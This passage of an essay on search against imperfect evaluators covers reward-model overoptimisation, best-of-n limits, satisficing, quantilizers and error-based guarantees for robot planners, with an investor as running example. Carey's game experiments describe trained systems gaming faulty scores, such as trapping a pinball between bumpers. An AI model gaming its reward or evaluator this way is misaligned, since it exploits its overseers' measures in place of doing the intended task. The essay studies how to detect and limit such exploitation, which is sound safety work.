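To tell whether a wider search is still helping, a reasoner has to find out whether the true value of her pick is still rising. Rising scores don't show this, because in a blind search the highest of 100 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 10. A growing gap between score and true value doesn't show that the search has stopped helping, either. With ordinary noise, the investor's disappointment more than doubled between 10 proposals and 1,000, but so did the value of what she picked.

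She doesn't have to repeat the search at each breadth. If she has one pool of K options with their scores and known outcomes, she can calculate the expected outcome of best-of-n for any n up to K. When the options are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the option at rank j has the highest score among n options drawn at random with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula to test reward models in *Whether or Where?*.

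Suppose the investor looks back at eight old proposals. In order of her original scores, from lowest to highest, they turned out to be worth 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and −3.

| Proposals considered | Average true value of her pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 8 | −3.00 |

The investor's judgement is excellent until the last proposal, and she should have read only two at a time. But the whole decline comes from one proposal, which may have failed through bad luck. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over about 500 separate pools. An investor with one pool should treat a decline as a reason to look closely at the top-ranked proposals.

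Comparing only two search breadths can also mislead. In one group of robot tasks, the safe completion rate was 56% with 5 candidates, 48% with 30 and 56% with 75. Testing only 5 and 30 would have shown a decline, while testing only 30 and 75 would have shown an improvement. Each figure is based on a few dozen attempts, so the dip may be due to chance.

The measure of true value must not share the evaluator's flaws. The researchers could easily measure true value because they had either made the evaluator worse on purpose or trained it on the judgements of a better one. The investor could use the actual results of past businesses, including those she turned down but someone else funded. For a new proposal, she could pay for a thorough audit of her top choice, or ask an adviser whose background differs from hers. If the adviser is charmed by the same founders, the two of them will agree however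 many proposals she considers, and comparing their judgements won't reveal her errors.

A reasoner whose scores have no natural units, such as those from a reward model, need not worry about the size of the gap between score and true value. She only needs to check whether true value stops rising while the score keeps rising.

### Checking accuracy at the top of the ranking

The errors that a search exploits are easier to find by checking its winners than by measuring the evaluator's average accuracy, as people often do. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is adversarial, as in the earlier model. If the investor takes 20 proposals at random and compares her scores with what happened, she has only a 2% chance of finding an adversarial one. If she instead checks the winners of 20 separate searches of 100 proposals each, her chance is about 86%, because an adversarial proposal wins any search that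 contains it.

Gui and colleagues turn this idea into a test they call tail calibration. They rank the options by score and check how average true value changes as the score rises. They prove that the average result of best-of-n can fall as n grows only if average true value falls somewhere along this ranking. As n grows, the result depends more on the highest-scoring options. With 64 options, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

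The main test used public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. It compared the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring with the share among all 32. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top four were correct at least as often as the full set. The six failures all came from one set of programming problems. In one failure, accuracy peaked when the evaluator chose between two programs and was about 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three others, choosing between two programs was already less accurate than picking one at random, and choosing among 32 was between 8 and 17 points less accurate than random.

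Gui and colleagues then split the data in half, used one half to choose a limit on n and tested the limit on the other. The check on the top four rated cases in which a limit clearly helped as riskier than cases in which it didn't about 98% of the time. An ordinary measure of how well the evaluator ranks responses overall did the same about 97% of the time, so the check added little on these data. The six failing evaluators ranked responses about as badly as a coin toss, or worse, so anyone who had checked their average accuracy would have distrusted them.

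An evaluator can rank options accurately and still give worse results as the search grows. Gui and colleagues simulated an evaluator that made larger errors on worse options. Its overall ranking accuracy was 83%, but results began to fall after 32 options, and their theory predicts that an unlimited search would end at the worst option.

The test also has limits that matter to anyone who hopes to use it as a certificate:

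- It can't detect flaws that are too rare to show up in the pool. A flaw confined to the top one in 10,000 options can affect at most 0.3% of searches among 32 options, but it can affect 63% of searches among 10,000. In the invented example for Gao and colleagues' curve, the peak came at 147 responses, so a test with 32 would have shown only the rise.
- It needs true outcomes for the options in the pool. Those are easy to get for a program that one can run, and hard to get for a choice of career.
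- A pass means that the top options are better than a random pick. They could still be worse than what a narrower search would have found, so the whole curve is more informative than a single comparison.
- The result holds for one generator. One reward model's top-scoring programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when one language model had written them, and 13 points less often when another had. An investor who starts getting her proposals from a different source has to test her judgement again.

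The test also doesn't reveal the cause. On a set of maths problems, one reward model did well when given both the question and the answer, but badly when given only the answer. In the answer-only case, its accuracy peaked with four answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The unfamiliar layout, rather than the missing question itself, may have caused much of this decline. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal layout and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, the clear decline disappeared.

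### Looking at what wins

A reasoner with no record of outcomes can still inspect the options her search selects. For example, an empty translation is obviously wrong, and anyone who had read a few of the exact search's results would have noticed. A selected option unlike any she has seen deserves a careful check, because she has never tested her judgement on one like it.

Strangeness is a weak test by itself. She searches widely partly to find unusual plans, and some of the best will look strange. Many bad winners also look normal, so checking only for oddities would miss them. Gui and colleagues found that the incorrect programs that the six failing evaluators had ranked near the top were more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, more likely to be valid code and more likely to contain a description of what the function did, but less likely to contain examples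 or tests.

Looking at how the winners change as the search widens may be more useful. Koehn and Knowles' translations got shorter with wider beams, which was a sign of the flaw before anyone had found an empty translation. The investor could pick her favourite from each of several piles of 10 proposals, then from each of several piles of 100, and compare the two sets. If the founders in the second set resemble her more but their customers and costs look no better, she has probably found one of her blind spots. A trend in something that might matter, such as the founders' experience, is harder to interpret, and she would need actual results to know whether it was a good sign.

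## Setting how widely to search

An investor whose searches turn up options she cannot judge reliably needs a rule for when to stop searching. Economists developed the classic stopping rules for people who judge every option correctly, an assumption that adversarial options violate.

### Stopping rules for an accurate judge

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the term satisficing in 1956 for choosing without comparing every option. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, a score that is good enough, and takes the first option that reaches it. If nothing reaches it after a while, she can lower the level and keep searching. Simon thought people choose this way because they lack the information or computing power to find the best option.

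If each further option costs something to examine, she can calculate how high to set the level. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, the right level is the one at which the cost of examining one more option equals the average amount by which that option would beat the level, counting zero when it falls short. She stops once her best option so far is above this level, which is the same whether she has one option left or many.

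Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the rule to sources that differ from each other. He pictured each source as a closed box with an unknown reward x, which the searcher can learn by paying a cost c and waiting. Each box has a reservation price z, which solves

c = β ∫ (x − z) dF(x) − (1 − β)z,

where the integral runs over rewards above z, F is the probability distribution of the reward, and β is a discount factor for the wait. With no wait, β is 1 and the formula reduces to the rule in the slides. The searcher always opens the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stops when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

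In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and after one period saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and better on average. The formula gives a reservation price of about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), the intuition in such cases is that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

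A box's reservation price rises when its good outcomes are more spread out, and doesn't depend on how bad its worst outcomes are. This makes sense if opening a box reveals what is inside, because the searcher can then refuse a bad reward. The investor can't refuse an adversarial proposal this way, because it looks to her like the best one she has read.

If she treats her scores as rewards, even ordinary noise makes the rule favor the sources she judges least accurately. Suppose two sources send proposals whose true values have the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each proposal costs 0.1 to read. She judges one source's proposals exactly, so its reservation price is 0.90. Her errors on the other source's proposals also have a standard deviation of 1. These errors spread out her scores, raising that source's reservation price to 1.53, so she reads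 its proposals first. If she halves each of those scores, as she should with errors this large, the price falls to 0.50 and she reads that source's proposals last.

Weitzman acknowledged that the rule "does not readily generalize", and his model leaves out risk aversion, among other things. But Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices remain optimal for many searchers who learn how good the options are as they search.

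### Adding the cost of being fooled

Weitzman noted that 1 − β can also stand for the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophe that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. An adversarial option works in much the same way, except that it can leave the searcher with a loss. Suppose each option has a probability p of being adversarial, in which case she takes it and loses L. With no waiting, the rule becomes

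c + p(L + z) = (1 − p) ∫ (x − z) dF(x),

where x is now her best estimate of an ordinary option's true value. The possibility of being fooled therefore acts like an extra cost of p(L + z) for each option. This is roughly pL when the loss is much larger than anything she could hope to gain.

In the earlier model of rare adversarial options, p was one in 1,000 and L was 10, so each proposal she reads adds about 0.01 to her expected loss. If reading itself subtracts another 0.01 per proposal, she should read about 15 on average, compared with about 28 if no proposal were adversarial. If reading itself subtracts nothing, she should take the first proposal that scores about 2.5 or more. She then reads about 25 on average and gets 1.24, slightly more than the 1.11 at the peak of V(n), because she can stop as soon as a good proposal arrives.

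The higher the aspiration level, the less satisficing limits the search. The table shows what happens in this model if reading takes no time or effort and she requires a higher score before she stops.

| Score she holds out for | Proposals read on average | Chance that she takes an adversarial one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 300 | 30% | −1.4 |
| 6 | 990 | 99% | −9.9 |

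Almost no ordinary proposal scores 6, so if she holds out for a 6, the proposal she accepts will probably be a trap. A satisficer should therefore base her threshold on what good options have actually been worth, and be suspicious if only a long search finds one that meets it.

### No optimal plan to hold out for

The philosopher John Pollock argued that outside small, artificial problems there is usually no optimal plan to find. If he is right, following these rules doesn't usually mean settling for less than the optimal plan. His example in *Against Optimality* is an office robot that can copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivering to office 1 takes fewer resources, so that plan seems best, but delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth more still, and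 the robot can keep adding useful errands to either plan. If a rational agent could adopt a plan only when no competing plan was better, it could hardly ever adopt one.

An agent could avoid this problem by comparing only plans that cover the rest of its life, since nobody can extend those, but Pollock replied that no real agent could construct one. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 (about 10^90) situations, which is more than his estimate of the number of particles in the universe.

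Pollock proposed that an agent keep a master plan, which combines everything it currently intends to do, and adopt any change that raises the plan's expected value. Unlike a satisficer, the agent still switches if it later finds a better plan. His argument makes it harder to treat a search through every plan as the ideal. But his procedure never ends, and the agent adopts whatever changes its evaluator scores as improvements. If the evaluator has flaws, the agent will eventually adopt a change that scores well only because of them, unless it first corrects its judgement using the results of earlier changes.

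### Choosing at random from the best

An agent can also limit a search by selecting less strictly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. Taylor's method, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which is a source of options that is reasonably safe when nobody selects among them, such as what a competent person would ordinarily do. It ranks those options by score, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth if q is 10%), and picks one of them at random in proportion to how often the base distribution produces it.

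The limit on harm has a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution, and let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm it would do. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that the quantilizer chooses option a with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most the sum of D(a)h(a)/q over all options, which is the expected harm of the base distribution divided by q. This bound holds regardless of which options are harmful or how highly the evaluator scores them.

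In the investor's model, a random proposal has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing her 10, so its expected harm is 0.01. If she picks at random from her top tenth, her expected harm can't exceed 0.1. It reaches that limit here, because every adversarial proposal is in the top tenth.

| Fraction kept, q | Limit on expected harm | Chance of choosing an adversarial proposal | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
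| 100% | 0.01 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 1.13 |
| 4% | 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.24 |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% | −10 |

The best result matches that of the satisficer who took the first score above 2.5, because the two procedures are the same. About 4% of proposals score above 2.5, and the first of these to arrive is a random pick from that 4%. Anyone who satisfices with a fixed aspiration level over independent options is therefore a quantilizer, so the same limit on harm applies.

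A similar limit holds for best-of-n. It can choose an option a only if a is among the n draws, so it chooses a with probability at most n times D(a), and the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of the base distribution. Best-of-25 and a quantilizer that keeps 4% therefore have the same limit, but in this model the quantilizer averages 1.24 and best-of-25 only 1.11. Best-of-25 averages less because some sets of 25 draws contain no very good option.

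One refinement is to discard the very highest scores too. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the*, an online discussion, says this can work if most disasters lie in, say, the top 0.01% and the task only needs something from the top 1%. It also warns that the best cutoff can be very sensitive to errors in one's knowledge of the distribution. For example, discarding the top 0.1% removes all of the investor's traps if they score higher than every other option, but none of them if they all score exactly 4, which is below the cutoff.

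Taylor's original guarantee assumes that the evaluator can overrate options but never underrate them. *When to use quantilization* explains why the base distribution also matters: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes he often makes. Carey examined what happens when the evaluator can also miss arbitrarily large benefits. Suppose half of the base options have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the hidden effects average zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer that picks from the top half loses 1,000 every time. The limit on harm still holds if one counts harms without subtracting benefits, but it is too loose to be much use. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

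Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games, giving each system a faulty score to pursue:

- In Mountain Car, the score was how far right the car was. A system trained to maximise it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, the score was how far a simulated robot leaned forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. Carey counted this as cheating.

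The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and did better than the maximisers in all three games. They did clearly better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two games. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, so we can't learn much from these experiments about when the guarantee matters in practice.

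The limit also covers only one choice at a time. *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that harms can multiply when an agent quantilizes separately over many correlated episodes, such as days of stock trading. If an agent makes ten choices, each from its top tenth, a particular sequence of choices can become up to ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution. To guard against a disaster that builds up over several steps, an agent should therefore quantilize over whole plans.

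### Counting search in bits

Bits give a common measure of how widely these procedures search. Each bit halves the options, so best-of-n uses log₂ n bits and a quantilizer uses log₂(1/q). Picking from the top quarter takes 2 bits, and taking the best of 10,000 draws takes about 13. The measure that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for reward models is about 1.4 bits lower for best-of-n when n is large.

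The rarity of adversarial options can also be measured in bits. If one option in 1,000 is adversarial, singling out the adversarial options takes about 10 bits of search, so a search of b bits chooses one with a probability of at most about 2^(b − 10). With 5 bits, or 32 options, that limit is about 3%, and each further bit doubles it. An investor who can guess the number of adversarial options to within a factor of ten knows to within about 3 bits how widely she can search at a given level of risk.

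Bits add up across stages, which makes hidden search easier to notice. If the investor picks the best of 100 proposals, each of which an assistant chose as the best of 100, they have used about 13 bits in total. If the assistant shares her judgement, she has in effect taken the best of 10,000 while reading only 100.

Targeted search uses up bits much faster. The founder who reached a one-in-a-million pitch in at most 20 changes gained 20 bits. The highly rated text that Kwa and colleagues found by steering corresponds to over 1,900 bits, but a random string of the same length corresponds to about as many. Bits measure how far a choice is from what the generator would normally produce, and only some of that distance comes from exploiting the evaluator.

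The scale also shows how little a cautious searcher can achieve. If only one plan in a billion from the base distribution would solve a problem, finding it takes about 30 bits, and the limit on expected harm is a billion times the expected harm of a plan drawn at random from that distribution. Someone who needs a plan that rare can't rely on a quantilizer for safety.

### A guarantee based on the evaluator's error

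None of these rules specifies how much search an agent's own evaluator can support. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive this amount from the size of the evaluator's errors. They studied robots that plan by searching against a reward model, but the mathematics applies to anyone choosing from a pool of scored options.

The rule needs three quantities. The estimated gain is how much higher, on average, the chosen option scores than a random pick from the pool. The error spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors across the pool. An error that every option shares adds nothing to σ. The distance moved, s, measures how far the agent's choice departs from a random pick. It is the root mean square of r − 1 over the pool, where r is an option's chance of selection divided by its chance under a random pick. A random pick has s = 0, and choosing equally among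 the best k of N options gives s = √(N/k − 1).

Bakshi and Bose prove that the agent can guarantee a true gain of

W = estimated gain − σs,

and no more, if all it knows about the errors is their spread. The estimated gain overstates the true gain only to the extent that the agent favours overrated options. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), this overstatement can't exceed σ times s, and it reaches that limit when the evaluator overrates each option in proportion to the extra weight the agent gives it.

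The same inequality limits the estimated gain to s times the spread of the scores. If the errors are spread as widely as the scores, no search can make W positive, and the safest policy is to pick at random. If the errors are less spread out, some amount of search guarantees a gain. Once scores and true values are on a common scale, a guaranteed gain requires the two to be positively correlated among the options the agent is choosing from.

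Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5.

| How the agent chooses | Estimated gain | Distance moved, s | Guaranteed gain, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 1.73 | 0.16 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 9.95 | −2.47 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 31.6 | −12.6 |
| Random pick from the best quarter of a large pool | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.41 |

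The guarantee for the single best option gets worse as n grows, because the top score rises slowly while s grows like the square root of n. Among 1,000 options, an error spread of 0.5 allows the evaluator to overrate one option by about 16 while judging the rest almost exactly, and in the worst case that option wins. The investor's one-in-1,000 trap is such an error. Spreading the choice over the best quarter limits the effect of any one error. Bakshi and Bose show that the best guarantee comes from weighting each option in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, with no weight on options below it. In this example, the right cut-off guarantees a gain of about 0.53.

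W is a guarantee, and the actual gain may be much higher. If the errors in this example were normal and independent of true value, picking the best of 1,000 would gain about 2.4 in true value, far more than any of the cautious choices. Someone with good reason to think her errors are like that would give up a lot by following W.

### Robots that searched too hard

Bakshi and Bose's robots started from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step the planner generated 256 variations on what the cloned policy would do, scored them with a reward model, and carried out a weighted average of them. A temperature setting determined how strongly the average favoured the highest scores. Bakshi and Bose call the search gentle when it favours them weakly and hard when it favours them strongly.

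Two of the tasks used simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. Others used a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. The comparisons for the arm came from a program that imitated a fallible judge or, for the drawer and the plate, from Bakshi and Bose, who didn't know which clip in each pair was better. The table gives the average true return, which is the total reward by the correct standard.

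| Task and comparisons | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The largest loss, 76% of the cloned policy's return, occurred when the reward model had learned from human comparisons. With that model, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the cloned policy always did. The Hopper result is less clear, because hard search made the robot fall over even with a perfect evaluator, which looked only 20 steps ahead. On the window task, hard search helped no matter how few comparisons the reward model had learned from.

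More comparisons made search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 500 synthetic comparisons, searching harder lowered performance on the drawer from 707 to 504, but with 2,000 it raised performance from 899 to 948. On the plate, searching harder still lowered performance from 977 to 319 with 2,000 comparisons. In a separate test, the robot took the best of N variations on the cloned policy's action. With 500 comparisons, this was worse than taking one variation at random on both tasks once N reached 16, but with 2,000 it was better at every N.

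Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict poor planning. The reward model trained on human comparisons predicted 97% of new comparisons correctly, the highest share of any model, yet it led to the worst planning. This is probably because the person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and planning depended on ordering exactly such pairs. One reward model for the drawer was 88% accurate on new comparisons, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return among the planner's own options.

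Bakshi and Bose therefore estimated σ from the planner's own options. They ranked the two options in each of 100 pairs by true return and counted the pairs that the reward model ranked the same way. If c is the fraction of pairs ranked the same way, the estimated correlation is sin(π(c − ½)), and σ is the spread of the scores times the square root of 1 minus the correlation squared. If 75 pairs match, σ is 71% of the spread of the scores. If 60 match, it is 95%, which allows little search. If 50 or fewer match, the planner doesn't search.

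With this rule, the robot completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. With the human comparisons, the planner did not search, and the robot opened the drawer every time. No other method was as safe. Averaging five reward models and subtracting their disagreement brought the drawer task with synthetic comparisons back to 801, but helped little on the plate task or with the human comparisons. Reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so their disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

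The rule made a bad search harmless, but on the drawer and plate tasks the robot would have done better following the cloned policy without searching. On the window task, where search helped, the rule reduced the benefit. The rule also needs a judge who doesn't share the evaluator's flaws. The robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs when the person whose comparisons had trained the reward model also compared the 100 pairs, but in all 10 when the other author compared them. Improving the evaluator where the search was going helped the drawer task most. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons on the planner's own attempts and subtracted the disagreement of five reward models, which raised the return under hard search to 975, above that of the cloned policy.

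These are small simulated tasks, mostly with 10 to 20 runs each, and in most of the tests of the rule the judge had access to true returns, which a real robot wouldn't have. They still give a fair picture of the trade-off between the guarantee and average gain. The cautious rule, when given the true σ, never did worse than a random pick at any of 2,042 individual moments. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst moments it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true return. A robot or person who makes many decisions in a row will probably meet some of those moments.

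### Losing to someone who searches more

In the 2022 discussion of Turner's essay, Wei Dai objected that caution may be uncompetitive. If one agent stops searching early and another with the same abilities and resources picks the best plan it can find anywhere, the second should win. Turner replied that searching more widely is the disadvantage, because an agent that searches every plan has to spend effort defending its judgement against the plans it finds. He thought it would be wiser not to look at most of them, and said that he usually considers at most three plans himself.

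Dai answered that even after ruling out most plans, an agent still picks the best-looking one left. People search in this limited way, and they still fall for scams and cults. Turner pointed out that in most of those cases someone else had designed the idea to win people over, though he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought. Another participant in the wider debate doubted that an agent could know which plans to rule out, since knowing that would already be much of the solution. There is also no reason to expect the plans a busy agent happens to skip to be the adversarial ones.

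In the investor's model, Turner is right about rivals with the same evaluator. A rival who reads 1,000 proposals loses 5.48 on average, while the investor gains 1.11 by reading 26. But about 37% of such rivals avoid every trap in a given search, and they gain an average of 2.29. After one round, the most successful investors will mostly be reckless ones who got lucky, and her clients may leave her for them. After five rounds, fewer than 1% of the reckless investors will have escaped every trap. Her caution is therefore the better strategy if the competition lasts long enough and the losers bear their own losses. If a single win decides everything, or if someone else pays for the failures, Dai's worry is justified.

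It is also justified if the rival has a better evaluator, because then the rival can safely search more widely. Turner's reply doesn't help against such a rival. The investor can only catch up by improving her own judgement.

### Trusting the base distribution

Every limit in this section is relative to some starting point. A quantilizer that keeps the top 4% of options can multiply the harm of its base distribution by up to 25. If one proposal in 1,000 is a trap, the risk of choosing one is up to 2.5%, but if founders have learned to exploit the investor and one in 50 is a trap, the risk is up to 50%. Bakshi and Bose's guarantee has the same weakness, because it covers only a gain over a random pick from the pool, and a random pick from a bad pool may be a disaster.

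A defender can reply that the base distribution is easier to check than the evaluator. The investor only needs to know how often an ordinary proposal from her usual sources would ruin her, not where her judgement fails, and she may have a record of that. But a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If she has seen the outcomes of 300 ordinary proposals and none was ruinous, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Keeping the top 4% would then carry a risk of up to 25%. To lower that maximum to 5%, she would have to keep the top 20% or find a source with a longer clean record.

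## Improving the evaluator

When Wei Dai, who had proposed the two remedies in the 2022 discussion, spoke of improving his evaluation process, Vivek Hebbar asked by what standard he wanted to improve it. The investor can answer that she wants profit, but someone choosing a career may be wrong about what makes a career good.

### The standard for a better evaluator

In Hebbar's own attempt at an answer, an agent might care about an idealised utility function, such as the values it would hold if it knew more and had thought for longer. It can't calculate that function, so its evaluator approximates it with rules of thumb. Suppose the agent considers scoring a vast number of plans and carrying out whichever scores highest. It knows roughly how its evaluator works, so it expects some of those plans to score very well but be worth very little by the idealised function. It therefore gives the wide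 search a low score and doesn't carry it out. It would also willingly replace its evaluator with one it believed to be a closer approximation.

But the agent has to use the old evaluator to pick the new one. Suppose confident people impress the investor too easily, and she wants to hire an adviser to correct this. If she interviews twenty candidates, she may well choose the most confident. Choosing an evaluator is itself a search, so considering more candidates can make the choice worse.

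Dai found Hebbar's idea tempting, but he didn't know his own ideal utility function and couldn't see what it would mean to approximate it. He had first read about one proposed ideal in a blog post, and he wondered what he had been approximating before that. He might also decide later that the ideal was a bad one, and he didn't see how the framework allowed for that. People get better at things they can't define, such as speaking grammatically, so the lack of a definition doesn't rule out approximating an ideal. But people learn grammar because others correct them, and an agent gets no comparable feedback on how far it is from its ideal values.

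Another participant suggested comparing two judgements that a person actually makes, foresight about how good a plan will be and hindsight about how good it was. A plan fools someone when she rates it far higher in foresight than in hindsight. She may have misjudged the facts, like an adviser who finds that an investment was much riskier for his client than he thought. Or she may have misjudged her own reaction, like someone who lets a friend talk her into trying coffee and finds it disgusting.

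Hindsight is the most usable of these standards because it produces data. Dai's evidence that his evaluator had flaws was a set of choices he later regretted. But hindsight can be wrong too. People can blame a good decision for bad luck, and they can't account for what they never find out. The worst case is a plan that changes the person who later judges it. Someone who joins a cult may look back on joining as the best decision of her life, and then her hindsight agrees with her foresight. To judge such a plan, she needs the opinion of someone it didn't change, or her own opinion from before she joined.

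### Correcting scores with prior knowledge

The simplest improvement uses what the reasoner already knows about options in general. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and her error on a particular option is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². If the option scores s, her best estimate of its true value is

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)](s − m).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of an unusual score that the investor should believe. In the earlier model of ordinary noise, τ² and σ² were equal, so she halved every score.

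If σ² is the same for every option, this correction removes her disappointment but doesn't change the order of the options, so she makes the same choice. An adversarial proposal that scored 6 now scores 3 and still comes first.

The correction changes her choice when she is more certain about some options than others. Suppose τ is 1, and she reads 50 proposals from a trade she knows, where σ is 0.5, and 50 from a field she doesn't, where σ is 2. If she picks the highest raw score, she nearly always chooses a proposal from the unfamiliar field, worth about 1.0 on average. The correction multiplies scores by 0.8 in her own trade and by 0.2 in the other field. She then nearly always chooses a proposal from her own trade, worth about 2.0 on average.

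She could also include traps in her prior. Suppose she knows that one proposal in 1,000 is adversarial, and that adversarial proposals have a value of −10 but score around 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary proposal rarely scores that high. Her best estimate of a proposal's value is then about 2.2 if it scores 4.5, 0.4 if it scores 5, and −9.5 if it scores 6. The correction now reverses the order of the highest-scoring proposals, as it should.

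All this depends on her knowing the right numbers. If she overestimates how well she understands a field, she will trust her scores there too much, and a wide search will tend to pick a proposal from that field. The prior is part of the evaluator, so a search can exploit errors in the prior too.

### Marking down unfamiliar options

A reasoner who doesn't know what scores adversarial options tend to get may still notice when an option is unlike those she has learned to judge. She can then subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from its score. Researchers call this pessimism because she acts on a low estimate when she is unsure.

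*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a way for reward models to measure how unfamiliar a response is. To score a response, a reward model first turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal features. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to predict those features on ordinary responses from the generator. This network predicts badly when a response is unlike its training data, so the size of its error can serve as the penalty.

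The researchers then had a small language model answer each problem up to 512 times, and trained the second network only on school maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder maths | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
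| Mixed reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Adding the penalty to the reward model improved accuracy on all three sets, but accuracy at n = 512 was still below its peak. The drop was small on school maths, although the paper's text describes a steady rise there, and about two fifths of the peak on mixed reasoning. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. This is useful evidence about a bad evaluator, but always choosing the most typical plan will not find an unusually good one.

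The penalty's weight and the size of the second network also need tuning. On school maths, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty made up a fifth of the total weight and 81.0% when it made up four fifths. Larger second networks predicted the features better but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they could also predict the features of strange answers. In one example, the penalty moved a wordy, wrong answer from first place among 1,000 to 996th. The researchers think this happened because the answer ignored the required format, so some of the benefit may come from penalising badly formatted answers and might not carry over to other kinds of decision.

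Pessimism can easily go too far. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier limited how far the chosen responses, as a whole, could drift from the generator's usual output. The method's accuracy didn't fall as n grew, but for most models it struggled to beat plain best-of-n at a well-chosen n. Such a limit holds back all unusual responses, even when the reward model is unlikely to be wrong about them.

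Marking down unfamiliar options can still be worthwhile when options take little effort to read. In the investor's first example, one proposal in 200 was excellent, one in 500 was a trap, and her average profit peaked at about $19,000. Suppose she refuses everything unfamiliar, and this removes all the traps but also half of the excellent proposals. She can then read 1,000 proposals and make about $93,000 on average. If one trap in ten looks familiar, the average falls to about $58,000, which is still three times the old peak. The rule is vulnerable to a swindler who knows it, because he will make his proposal look as ordinary as he can.

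### Learning from the search's own bad finds

Each trap that a search turns up reveals a flaw in the evaluator that the reasoner can correct. Bakshi and Bose made such corrections for the drawer task. This helps because it corrects the evaluator on the options that the search actually reaches.

How much she gains by correcting her flaws depends on how many she has and how often traps exploit each one. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a trap, and half the traps exploit one flaw, a quarter exploit another, and so on. A wide search will usually find the most commonly exploited flaw first. When she corrects it, she can read twice as many proposals at the same risk, and each further correction doubles the number again. Ten corrections would let her read about 1,000 times as many. But if the traps are spread evenly across a thousand flaws, ten corrections will make hardly any difference.

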